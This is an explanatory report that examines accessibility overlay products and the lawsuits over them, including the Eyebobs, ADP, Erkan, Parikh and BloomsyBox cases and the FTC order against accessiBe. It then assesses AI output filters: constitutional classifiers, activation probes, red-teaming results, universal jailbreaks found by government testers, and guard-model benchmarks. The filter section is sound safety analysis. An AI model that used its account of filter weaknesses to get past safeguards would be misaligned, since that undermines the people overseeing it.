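The argument from personal settings is stronger. In *The overlay personalization farce*, a review carried out between October 2021 and January 2022, Groves compared the toolbars of the major overlays with the features built into browsers and operating systems. Groves is a severe critic of these products but found some of their features useful, above all the control for line spacing, followed by the one for letter spacing, neither of which was built into browsers or operating systems. Several other features were worse than the built-in versions. Only one toolbar could enlarge text beyond 200%, and it often made lines overlap. All the toolbars had a control meant to stop animations, but it worked effectively in only three. Three toolbars had a keyboard navigation feature, and in each case it broke the behaviour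 that keyboard users expect.

Groves's main objection is that someone who needs high contrast on one website needs it on every website and in every other program, so the setting belongs on the person's own computer. Several of Kubesch's participants agreed, but others described exceptions. One changes settings for particular sites and would rather not adjust the whole system each time. Another could imagine using an overlay on a hotel's computer but wasn't very confident it would work.

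Help on the user's own computer can also avoid the conflicts. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that is an add-on for the screen reader NVDA. It uses the screen's contents and the screen reader's recent output to give step-by-step keyboard instructions, without changing the page or program. In a study with 12 screen reader users, people completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual tools, and with less effort. The tasks involved general computer use, so the study doesn't directly compare AskEase with overlays, but AskEase did help blind people by working with software they already knew.

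Some vendors no longer claim that automation is enough. AudioEye's *Overlays and Accessibility* concedes that overlay tools often leave the root problems in place, especially when a vendor sells them as a complete solution, and recommends combining AI with human experts and code changes. A Search Engine Land article that promotes AudioEye says that automated tools detect about two thirds of issues and fix about half of those, which would be about a third of the total. It adds that the remaining issues are often the ones most likely to lead to a lawsuit. AudioEye's *Study* also argues that the best tools finish their repairs before the visitor does anything, so that a screen reader gets clean code from the start. This would prevent some of the sudden jumps in focus, but it wouldn't help with the festival's false headings, which are just as confusing if they are there from the beginning.

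The technical tests looked at what overlays do automatically, so they don't settle whether combining overlays with human work is effective. Hartman and Gorichanaz conclude that people still have to test for most accessibility errors and work out how to fix them, which is close to AudioEye's current position. If a specialist asks the clothing shop for the names of its three shades and enters them by hand, customers will hear the right names, and it makes little difference to them whether the names are in the site's code or added by a script. The script is worth paying for mainly when the owner can't edit the code, for instance because the product page comes from an outside supplier.

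## Did overlays protect the businesses that bought them?

Overlay vendors have sold protection from lawsuits along with accessibility. Tribeca Skin Center's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) quotes accessiBe's website answering "Does accessiBe protect me from lawsuits?" with "Absolutely!" But about a quarter of the website accessibility suits that trackers counted in 2025 were against businesses with an overlay. In the two best-documented dismissals, the judges relied mainly on work the businesses had done on their sites besides installing an overlay.

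Most of these suits invoke Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars disability discrimination by businesses open to the public. The Act doesn't adopt WCAG, but lawyers commonly treat it as the test. The National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer’s Remediation Efforts* (2026) explains that a private plaintiff can ask a federal court to order changes but can't get damages for a past violation. The business still has to pay its own lawyers, and often the plaintiff's. Claims under state law can add damages.

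According to Tribeca's complaint, such claims rarely, if ever, reach a verdict, so courts have hardly ever had to decide whether an overlay made a site accessible. Many of the suits are also nearly identical. Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counts 160 federal filings that month. Of the 92 complaints it examined closely, 97% came from plaintiffs who had sued before, and one law firm had filed 34%.

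### What the lawsuit counts show

The monthly counts of suits against companies that use a widget, another word for an overlay, in UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to 1,416, or about 28% of the 5,114 suits in the report. *Who gets sued* (LoPresti, 2026) compares the main trackers and gives similar shares from another tracker, EcomBack: 722 of 3,188 suits in 2024 (23%), 983 of 3,948 in 2025 (25%) and 265 of 1,037 in the first quarter of 2026 (26%).

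The totals are rough. UsableNet counts suits over mobile apps and video as well as websites, and another of its pages gives 4,928 suits for 2025, which would raise the widget share to 29%. Its report says data collection ended on December 15, yet the December figures are as large as a full month's. UsableNet says federal filings fell slightly in 2025, while the law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted a 27% rise, from 2,452 to 3,117. But the two trackers that look for widgets both find them in roughly a quarter of cases.

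UsableNet concludes that overlay widgets "offer little protection against legal claims". The company sells competing services, and its figures alone can't support that conclusion because they don't include the number of comparable businesses that have an overlay and weren't sued.

Suppose 50,000 American websites are at similar risk of a suit. (The number is invented, but changing it would not affect the comparison between sites with and without overlays.) UsableNet's figures, 1,416 suits against sites with an overlay and 3,698 against the rest, would then give these rates:

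| Share of the 50,000 sites with an overlay | Suits per 100 sites with an overlay | Suits per 100 sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| 28% | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The same lawsuit count could mean that sites with overlays face more than three times the usual risk, or little more than half of it.

HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac*, a regular survey of how websites are built, measures how common overlays are across the whole web. That is the wrong comparison group because most websites have almost no risk of an ADA suit. Online shops and food businesses account for 91% of the suits in UsableNet's report, and 36% of the 500 largest online retailers faced at least one suit in 2025. If overlays are more common among American shops than on the web generally, as seems likely from the way vendors market them, comparing the 28% with a figure for the whole web would make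 overlays look much worse than they are.

Even the right usage figure wouldn't isolate the overlay's effect. Businesses often buy an overlay after a complaint, and a business that has faced one suit may well face another. UsableNet counts 1,427 suits in 2025 against companies that had already been sued, equal to 45% of its federal cases. Some overlay customers were therefore at high risk before they installed anything. UsableNet also describes the overlay customers that were sued as already using a widget, but doesn't explain in its description of its methods when or how its team checked. If a business installed an overlay the week after receiving a complaint, a later check would count it as a customer the overlay had failed to protect.

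An overlay could make a business either less or more likely to be sued. Some lawyers have used automated scanners to pick targets, so an overlay that clears the faults a scanner reports might take a site off their lists. Tribeca's complaint alleges that an overlay attracts suits by marking a business as having taken a flawed shortcut. Both might be true of different law firms. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar businesses over time and compare those that installed an overlay with those that didn't.

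The counts make it very hard to believe that an overlay prevents lawsuits. If it did, almost all of the 1,416 businesses must have installed their overlays after the complaint arrived, but in several well-documented cases the overlay was already there.

### Eyebobs and ADP

Anthony Hammond Murphy, who uses a screen reader, sued the glasses retailer Eyebobs over a website with accessiBe's overlay. According to the complaint, quoted by the accessibility company Level Access, the overlay itself made the site unusable for some screen reader users after they opened its accessibility statement. The complaint also listed faults the overlay had not fixed. Screen readers skipped the star ratings on products. They also did not announce a pop-up offering 10% off, so a blind customer could pay more than a sighted one for the same glasses.

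After eight months the two sides proposed a settlement. Eyebobs would pay its own legal fees and $16,000 towards Murphy's. It would hire an accessibility consultant within six months and complete an audit within nine. Within 18 months it would train the staff who design and maintain the site and change how it handles bugs, so that accessibility barriers get fixed too. No court ruled on the allegations. But Eyebobs had already bought a product that accessiBe advertised as a substitute for this kind of work, and now it had to do the work as well.

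The account, which calls overlays "wholly insufficient solutions", is an advertisement that eSSENTIAL Accessibility wrote for its own auditing and training services. The company has since merged with Level Access, which has added a note saying that its view of overlays has changed, partly because of advances in AI. Level Access' business has also changed. Its press release *From Big Box to Boutique* describes UserWay, one of the best-known overlay vendors, as "a Level Access company".

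The settlement with ADP, a large supplier of payroll and personnel software, deals with overlays more directly. The San Francisco LightHouse for the Blind, whose employees had to use ADP's products, sued ADP in September 2020. ADP was using AudioEye's overlay at the time, according to LFLegal, the website of the disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold. In the agreement, announced in December 2021, ADP accepted a schedule for making its websites and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 level AA. The agreement names AudioEye's and accessiBe's products as examples of overlays and says such products "will not suffice".

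The clause, which critics of overlays often quote, shows that a blind people's organisation that had dealt with a site using an overlay wanted a written promise that the repairs would go beyond one, and that ADP, which had been paying for the overlay, agreed. But it is easy to give the clause too much weight. It begins "For the purpose of this Agreement", so it binds only ADP. The two parties negotiated it, and no judge examined AudioEye's product before they agreed to it. It also refers to overlays as they were in 2021.

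### Two cases that businesses won

accessiBe's best example of a court victory is Erkan v. Hidalgo. Nihal Erkan, who is legally blind, tried to use the website of David Hidalgo, a Manhattan plastic surgeon, to find out about a facelift. Erkan alleged that vague links, inaccurate alt text and inaccessible drop-down menus made this impossible, and sued in December 2023. In its account of the case, accessiBe describes Hidalgo as already using accessWidget when the suit arrived. If so, the widget had not kept the suit away, but accessiBe argues that it helped to end it.

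Frederic Block, in *Memorandum and Order*, dismissed the case on two grounds. One was standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a real stake in the case. Erkan had to show a genuine intention to return to the site, and the complaint offered little beyond the fact that the surgery was a car ride away. This ground was unrelated to the website's condition and would have been enough on its own to dismiss the case.

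The other ground was mootness, meaning that the court had nothing left to remedy. A business that fixes its site after being sued must show that the alleged violation isn't reasonably likely to recur and that its effects are completely gone. Hidalgo's evidence came from Brandon Shaw, whose company had built and maintained the site. After the suit, Shaw had audited the site, expanded the alt text, put visible labels above the contact form's fields, adjusted the menu and planned monthly monitoring. Shaw also mentioned that the site had an accessibility widget.

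The judge found "the audit and adjustments" sufficient. In its account of the opinion, accessiBe includes "the site's use of an accessibility widget" among the measures the judge found sufficient. That phrase comes from an earlier sentence in the opinion, which lists what Shaw's statement covered. The judge never names accessWidget in the opinion, or considers what the widget did or whether it would have been enough alone.

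The company's claim has some basis, since the widget was among the measures that Shaw described, and the judge may have given it some weight. accessiBe may also have helped through services provided by people. Its *How a New York plastic surgeon got a digital accessibility lawsuit dismissed* describes a case manager, a consultation with an ADA lawyer, tests with several tools and a report answering the complaint, and quotes Hidalgo as grateful for the documents. A customer who buys only a script might not get these services, and accessiBe advises readers of its account not to rely solely on automation.

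accessiBe also says that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to meet accessibility standards. That may well be true, but it means little if these cases almost never reach a verdict. Eyebobs didn't lose in court either.

Jones v. Moscot, from March 2026, shows what evidence can persuade a court. A blind customer alleged that missing alt text, unannounced pop-ups and mouse-only controls had kept them from buying sunglasses on Moscot's website. Egan (2026), a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, which often defends such cases, describes Moscot's response. The company's director of e-commerce stated that an accessibility consultant had been working on the site since 2023, and had investigated every alleged barrier and found none that prevented a purchase. The consultant had found one minor fault, which Moscot fixed. The company also filed the consultant's report and described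 how it would maintain the site.

Jones filed no evidence in reply and wrongly argued that the court couldn't consider evidence from outside the complaint. The court dismissed the case as moot, but without prejudice, so Jones can file an amended complaint or sue in state court under New York's civil rights laws.

The ruling doesn't establish that Moscot's site was accessible, because nobody contested the company's evidence. That evidence came from Moscot and a consultant it was paying. It included the site's score, which was among the highest of the online shops the consultant worked with, but a site with a high score can still have serious faults. A plaintiff with an expert and a recording of a failed purchase might have had a different result. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), a newsletter article on the case, identifies the consultant as Level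 Access. Moscot won by showing years of human work, while Level Access's subsidiary UserWay was defending a suit from a florist who had bought a widget.

An overlay alone would be weak evidence for mootness, because its repairs disappear if the owner stops paying, and a business would have trouble showing that the faults won't come back. Neither judge had to decide this. Missouri has also passed a law that rewards prompt repair, which was due to take effect in August 2026. According to LoPresti, if a business takes substantial steps in good faith within 90 days of written notice, any later claim is presumed abusive. Someone will eventually have to decide whether installing an overlay counts as a substantial step.

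### What the FTC settled with accessiBe

Website owners could still argue that the vendor should pay because it had told them the product would work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up part of that argument in January 2025, when it announced a complaint against accessiBe and a proposed settlement. The FTC challenged the claim that accessWidget could make any website WCAG-compliant. It also alleged that accessiBe had formatted articles and reviews on other websites to look like independent opinions and had not disclosed its connections to the reviewers. Business owners who looked for a second opinion might therefore have been reading the vendor's advertising.

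These remain allegations, since accessiBe settled without admitting them. The FTC approved the final order 3-0 after a public comment period. The order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any site WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. It also forbids accessiBe from misrepresenting reviews as independent and requires it to disclose connections with endorsers that readers wouldn't expect. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

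So accessiBe may keep selling accessWidget, and may repeat the old promise if it can one day support it. The order restricts what the company tells buyers, which suits the FTC's role of protecting customers from deception. It doesn't address the condition of the websites that already had the product.

accessiBe also had to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. At $490 for a year of the cheapest plan, that would refund about 2,000 annual subscriptions. It wouldn't go far if customers also wanted their legal costs back. If each of them had paid what Eyebobs agreed to pay Murphy's lawyers, $1 million would cover 62.

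### Customers who sued their vendors

Some customers have gone to court to recover those costs. Tribeca Skin Center, the clinic whose complaint quotes the "Absolutely!" answer, bought accessiBe's $490 plan in August 2022 and renewed it a year later, according to Accessibility.com's *Accessibility Tool Procurement*. The clinic was later sued over its website's accessibility, and in June 2024 it sued accessiBe on behalf of all the company's customers. The case, Parikh v. accessiBe, is named after the clinic's owner. Dillon Music, a music shop, joined the case, and in June 2025 the judge let a third business, Safe Life Defense, join too, according to midpage's *Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C. v. Accessibe, Inc* (2025).

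All three accounts are much the same. accessiBe had promised compliance, and a "Litigation Support Package" if a customer was sued. Its website said the material it provided should be enough "to stop any lawsuit in its tracks". The businesses allege that when they were sued, accessiBe sent them a report calling their sites compliant, assured them that the claims were invalid, and referred them to outside lawyers at their own expense.

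accessiBe replied that its terms of service disclaimed all warranties and limited what it could owe a customer to six months of fees or $50, whichever was more. On the $490 plan, six months of fees is $245. According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week*, the judge, Kevin Castel, ruled in March 2026 that those terms did bind the three businesses, and dismissed most of their claims. The warranty claim failed because the widget is a service and the relevant law covers goods. The claim under New York's consumer law failed because accessiBe sells to businesses.

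The claim for breach of contract survived despite a clause that limited recovery to a nominal sum. Under New York law, such a clause can't protect a company from liability for its own gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The complaint alleged that accessiBe's internal testers had found WCAG errors on nearly every website they tested. If that is true, the company may have kept promising full compliance when its own staff had evidence against it. The judge found this enough to make gross negligence plausible.

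At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The newsletter's heading for the case refers to accessiBe's "Own Fraud", and its text states as fact that the company knew it could not deliver what it promised, but no court has found that. The judge gave the FTC settlement no weight in the decision. The plaintiffs still have to produce the testers' reports or similar evidence, and accessiBe will have a chance to respond.

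The other case concerns BloomsyBox, an online florist that subscribed to UserWay's widget in July 2023. According to the February 2026 *Report and Recommendation* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, BloomsyBox alleges that UserWay's website promised "full WCAG & ADA compliance from day one" and told customers they could "avoid lawsuits with only a single line of code". The florist alleges that the site also advertised legal help with a $1 million guarantee.

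Five months later BloomsyBox was sued in a class action over its website and asked UserWay for legal help. UserWay replied that legal support came only with an annual plan, so the florist bought one. Hours later UserWay sent it a "Legal Action Guide" with general information about the ADA and a summary of the claims against it. Within four days UserWay had marked the matter closed. BloomsyBox hired its own lawyer and eventually paid to settle.

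A magistrate judge, who assists the district judge assigned to the case, recommended letting two claims proceed, one under Delaware's consumer fraud law and one for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without taking reasonable care. The magistrate wrote that UserWay's promises were too specific and measurable to count as ordinary sales talk. The district judge still had to approve the recommendation, and LFLegal's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025) described approval as likely in an update posted four days later.

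The outcomes in the two cases are almost mirror images:

| Claim | accessiBe (judge's ruling) | UserWay (magistrate's recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | May proceed | Dismiss |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | May proceed |
| State consumer law | Dismissed | May proceed |
| Federal warranty law | Dismissed | Dismiss |

(The federal warranty claim failed both times for the same technical reason. A class action under that law needs at least 100 named plaintiffs, and BloomsyBox was 99 short.)

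Much of the difference comes from the contract terms. UserWay's terms promised only "commercial efforts" to help a site become compliant, far less than its advertising promised. BloomsyBox argued that it had never had a fair chance to read those terms and that they didn't bind it, but it had also sued for breach of the contract they formed. The magistrate concluded that BloomsyBox had not properly alleged that a contract existed. Without an enforceable contract, though, UserWay couldn't use a clause in the terms to exclude the promises in its advertising, so the misrepresentation claim survived. In New York the terms did bind the customers, so they had a contract to sue on, but they can get past its liability cap only by proving something worse than an ordinary failure to deliver.

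A customer in this position also has to contradict its earlier defense. When BloomsyBox was sued in New York, it told the court that its website met the accessibility standards, but in its Delaware case against UserWay it says that the widget never achieved this. UserWay asked the magistrate to hold BloomsyBox to its earlier claim. The magistrate declined because BloomsyBox had settled the New York case before any court accepted that claim. A business that won its first case by convincing the court that its site was compliant might be held to that claim when it sued the vendor.

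### Who has paid so far

The first person harmed is the one who can't use the site. Murphy alleged missing out on a discount, and the LightHouse's employees had trouble with software they needed for their jobs. Federal law gives such people no damages, and at best they get a better website months or years later. If the case ends in a private payment, as BloomsyBox's did, they may not get even that, because a payment doesn't fix the website.

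Most of the money has come from the businesses that bought the overlays. Eyebobs agreed to pay $16,000 and its own lawyers, and to fund the audit, the consultant and the training. BloomsyBox says it paid for two subscriptions, a lawyer, a settlement and proper repairs to its site. Tribeca Skin Center says that legal claims over its site cost it thousands of dollars, on top of its subscriptions. BloomsyBox and Tribeca made these claims in lawsuits against the vendors, so they have a reason to count every expense. But there is little doubt that a business pays for its own defence, because disabled customers sue the company that runs the website, whoever supplied the script. The law also gives that company no easy way to pass the bill on.

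The vendors have paid comparatively little. The only large sum in any of these cases is the $1 million accessiBe owed under the FTC's order, which came from a settlement over advertising. There has been no finding in Parikh or BloomsyBox that a vendor broke its contract or misled a customer. If accessiBe's liability cap holds, a customer on the $490 plan with costs like Eyebobs's could recover $245 of the $16,000, or about 1.5%.

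With a cap that low, a vendor has little financial reason to check whether its product does what the advertising promises. It collects subscriptions from every customer and risks half a year's fees when one is sued. Some vendors may have checked anyway. If the allegation about accessiBe's internal testers is true, accessiBe did check, found errors nearly everywhere, and kept selling the same promise. This allegation is the part of the Parikh case that could shift some of the loss back to the vendor. In November 2026, Accessibility.com still described the merits of the case as a matter for the court.

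## How do AI output filters work, and how much do they catch?

The best-documented AI filter blocked about 95% of attacks in its developer's tests, and its successor refuses roughly one request in 2,000. But outside experts have found a way through every protected system they have reported testing. General-purpose filters that anyone can download vary widely, and the highest-scoring one in a recent comparison missed about two thirds of the harmful requests that were new to it.

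### What each kind of filter can see

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can check why it blocked something. But a list containing "nerve agent" would block a student who asks about the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, and it would miss any harmful request that doesn't contain a listed word.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Most of the newer filters are language models that developers have trained further for this job, so they can process a whole sentence in context. An input classifier scores the request before there is an answer, while an output classifier scores the answer and may not have the request. For example, the answer "Yes, you can leave it running overnight with the windows closed" is good advice about a dehumidifier but could kill someone who asked about a petrol generator.

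An exchange classifier gets both the request and the answer, so it can tell the two cases apart. It costs more to run than a smaller model that scores only the answers.

A probe uses information that never appears in the text. For every word fragment a language model processes, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

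probability = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled exchanges, and σ is a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per fragment, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

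A probe doesn't change the model, so it is still an add-on layer. But using one requires access to the model's activations, so a business that rents a closed model over the internet can add its own classifier but not a probe.

### From a written list to a running score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds a filter from a plain-English document called a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden kinds include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

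A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every permitted and forbidden category. Other programs rephrase and translate this material, and generate attacks modelled on known jailbreaks. The team adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trains the classifiers on all of it. The permitted categories are included because a classifier that had seen only forbidden chemistry might well block all chemistry.

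If a new danger appears, the company can add a category to the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The output classifier has to check an answer while the user is reading it. After each word fragment, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if that estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a model answers a question about nerve agents with a paragraph on the treaty that bans them. The score might stay near 0.1 for that whole paragraph. If the next paragraph turned to production, the score would climb past 0.8 and the answer would stop, so the user would see only the treaty paragraph and the first few words about production.

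Nobody can unsend a stopped answer or take back the decision to stop it. What matters in use is therefore the highest score so far:

score after fragment n = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Training the classifier on this maximum matches how it will work, but each example then corrects only the highest-scoring fragment, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start by training on the separate score at each fragment and gradually shift to the maximum.

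### Anthropic's 2025 tests

Anthropic tested its own product by paying outsiders to attack it. It invited 405 people to a red-teaming programme, in which participants try to break a system to expose its weaknesses, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

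The participants submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine had more than six such answers. When the researchers required detail similar to an unprotected model's, no report had more than five.

However, this was a prototype, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No company could sell that.

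The team then built a usable version to block help with chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it, using attack methods left out of its training data. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded against a Claude model with ordinary safety training from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

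The strongest evidence about human attackers comes from a system that people spent thousands of hours attacking, but that system refused nearly half of all requests. The system with a refusal rate low enough for practical use was attacked only by a program. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later acknowledged that someone had found a universal jailbreak for the first generation during a bug bounty.

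Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of the participants' requests:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these requests, the filters stopped far more harmful answers than the safety training did. But participants had been trying to get past filters, and many had apparently changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model didn't give a harmful answer. The table doesn't show how well safety training handles blunt requests, which are much more common.

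The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wanted to build a weapon would need correct answers at many stages. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That calculation overstates the filter's protection because it treats the steps as independent, when a method that works for one question will often work for the next. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere.

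### The January 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, redesigned the system after further testing had exposed attacks that separate input and output classifiers couldn't reliably recognise. In the new design, a probe screens every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that gets both sides of the conversation, and the final score combines the two:

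final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Using two stages lets the company set the probe to flag messages on weaker evidence. If the probe wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the usual result is just a second check, which uses a little more computing.

Combining the scores helps because the two components tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe was nearly as good as the separate classifier, and the pair did better than either. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

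The paper compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
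| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the last system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%. The computing figure is probably the paper's most secure claim, since it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to break the system.

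The improvement in security is less certain, because the test found only one vulnerability. If the new system were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average (198,000 × 13 ÷ 695,000). Assuming vulnerabilities occur independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new version is probably stronger, but the test doesn't establish by how much.

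The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic describes an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper's chemical-weapons filter. In the table above, Anthropic's later implementation of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the fall from there is about a third. The two intermediate systems in the table refused less than the final one.

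The exchange classifier offers some evidence that add-on layers fail because they lack information. Cunningham and colleagues trained it the same way as their standard input classifier, but had it score the answer as well. Vulnerabilities per query fell by about half. The experiment isn't clean, because a larger model was now checking the answers, and the counts are again small. Still, the result is consistent with that of the accessibility checkers that made fewer mistakes once they could operate a page.

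Attacks that get past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on very hard science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A novice with no way to check the answers would have trouble using them. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that lowers the score less.

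### What outside testers found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, and found universal jailbreaks. One of these jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure the whole system instead of patching a single fault.

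These testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, including internal documents, unprotected versions of the models and direct access to the classifiers' scores, so we can't use their success to estimate how often real attackers succeed. But it does show that a jailbreak may exist even when nobody finds one in a bug bounty. For example, according to a footnote in the 2026 paper, no participant in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table above, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

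The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers several companies and states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model into answering biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement.

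The institute attributes that improvement to new safety training and faster repairs as well as real-time monitoring, including Anthropic's classifiers. In one of its comparisons, an expert working with a single model needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. The institute points out that companies may design a monitoring model for only one category, which leaves the others much easier to reach.

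In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

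Some failures have nothing to do with the classifier's judgement. During the 2025 red-teaming, a programming error let through up to 128 more word fragments after the filter had flagged an answer. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered chats in a risk assessment. Even an accurate classifier can't catch anything in traffic that doesn't pass through it, though Anthropic also uses offline monitoring and access controls.

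### Filters that anyone can install

Most organisations that build on a language model don't have Anthropic's classifiers, but many can use a guard model, a ready-made classifier for harmful text in general. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and others publish guard models for free.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most came from published collections, but 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the published prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that every model did substantially worse on the new prompts.

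For some of the models, though, most of that drop is an illusion. Accuracy counts harmless prompts that a model correctly allows, and these made up about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allows almost everything will score fairly well on the first set and terribly on the second, without getting any worse at spotting harm. Young's totals make it possible to separate out the harmful prompts. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new ones:

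| Guard model | Published harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than its total, so these figures are approximate.)

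The three strongest models did fall a long way, but the other two started much lower. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts both times, even though Young's figures for it fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

Young suspects that the strongest models had seen some of the published prompts in training, but can't prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful and written to get past filters. Either explanation makes a published score less reliable for buyers. Accessibility checkers had a similar problem, since their coverage depended heavily on which faults were on the test pages.

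Two of the guard models also sometimes wrote a reply to the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's did so in 13.6% of its responses and one of IBM's in 11.1%. A guard model's output normally goes to another program, so users wouldn't necessarily see the reply, but the program wouldn't get the classification it needs.

Young tested only in English and left out commercial filters, including Anthropic's, because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Anthropic's classifiers therefore can't be compared directly with the models Young tested. They also have a narrower task, since they cover a few kinds of weapon, while a guard model may have to handle everything from harassment to fraud. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guard models in eight domains, found that each was strong in some domains and weak in others. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught about 80% of the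 harmful items in one part of the benchmark and 27% in another.

Language also makes a difference, though a smaller one in the best study of it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, both guard models and general ones, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the model separates harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100. On general harmful requests, scores were on average 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the hardest.

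Local subject matter caused far more trouble in one part of the benchmark, which consisted of requests for content, such as misinformation, that would offend or mislead people in a particular country. GPT-4o scored 65.2 on these requests in English, compared with 94.9 on general requests in English. Some of that gap comes from the measure, which tends to give lower scores when fewer items are harmful, as was probably the case here. The human annotators also disagreed more about cultural material, for example over whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. GPT-4o did well on some local material, scoring 98 or more in either language on requests that local people had written about their own customs and taboos.

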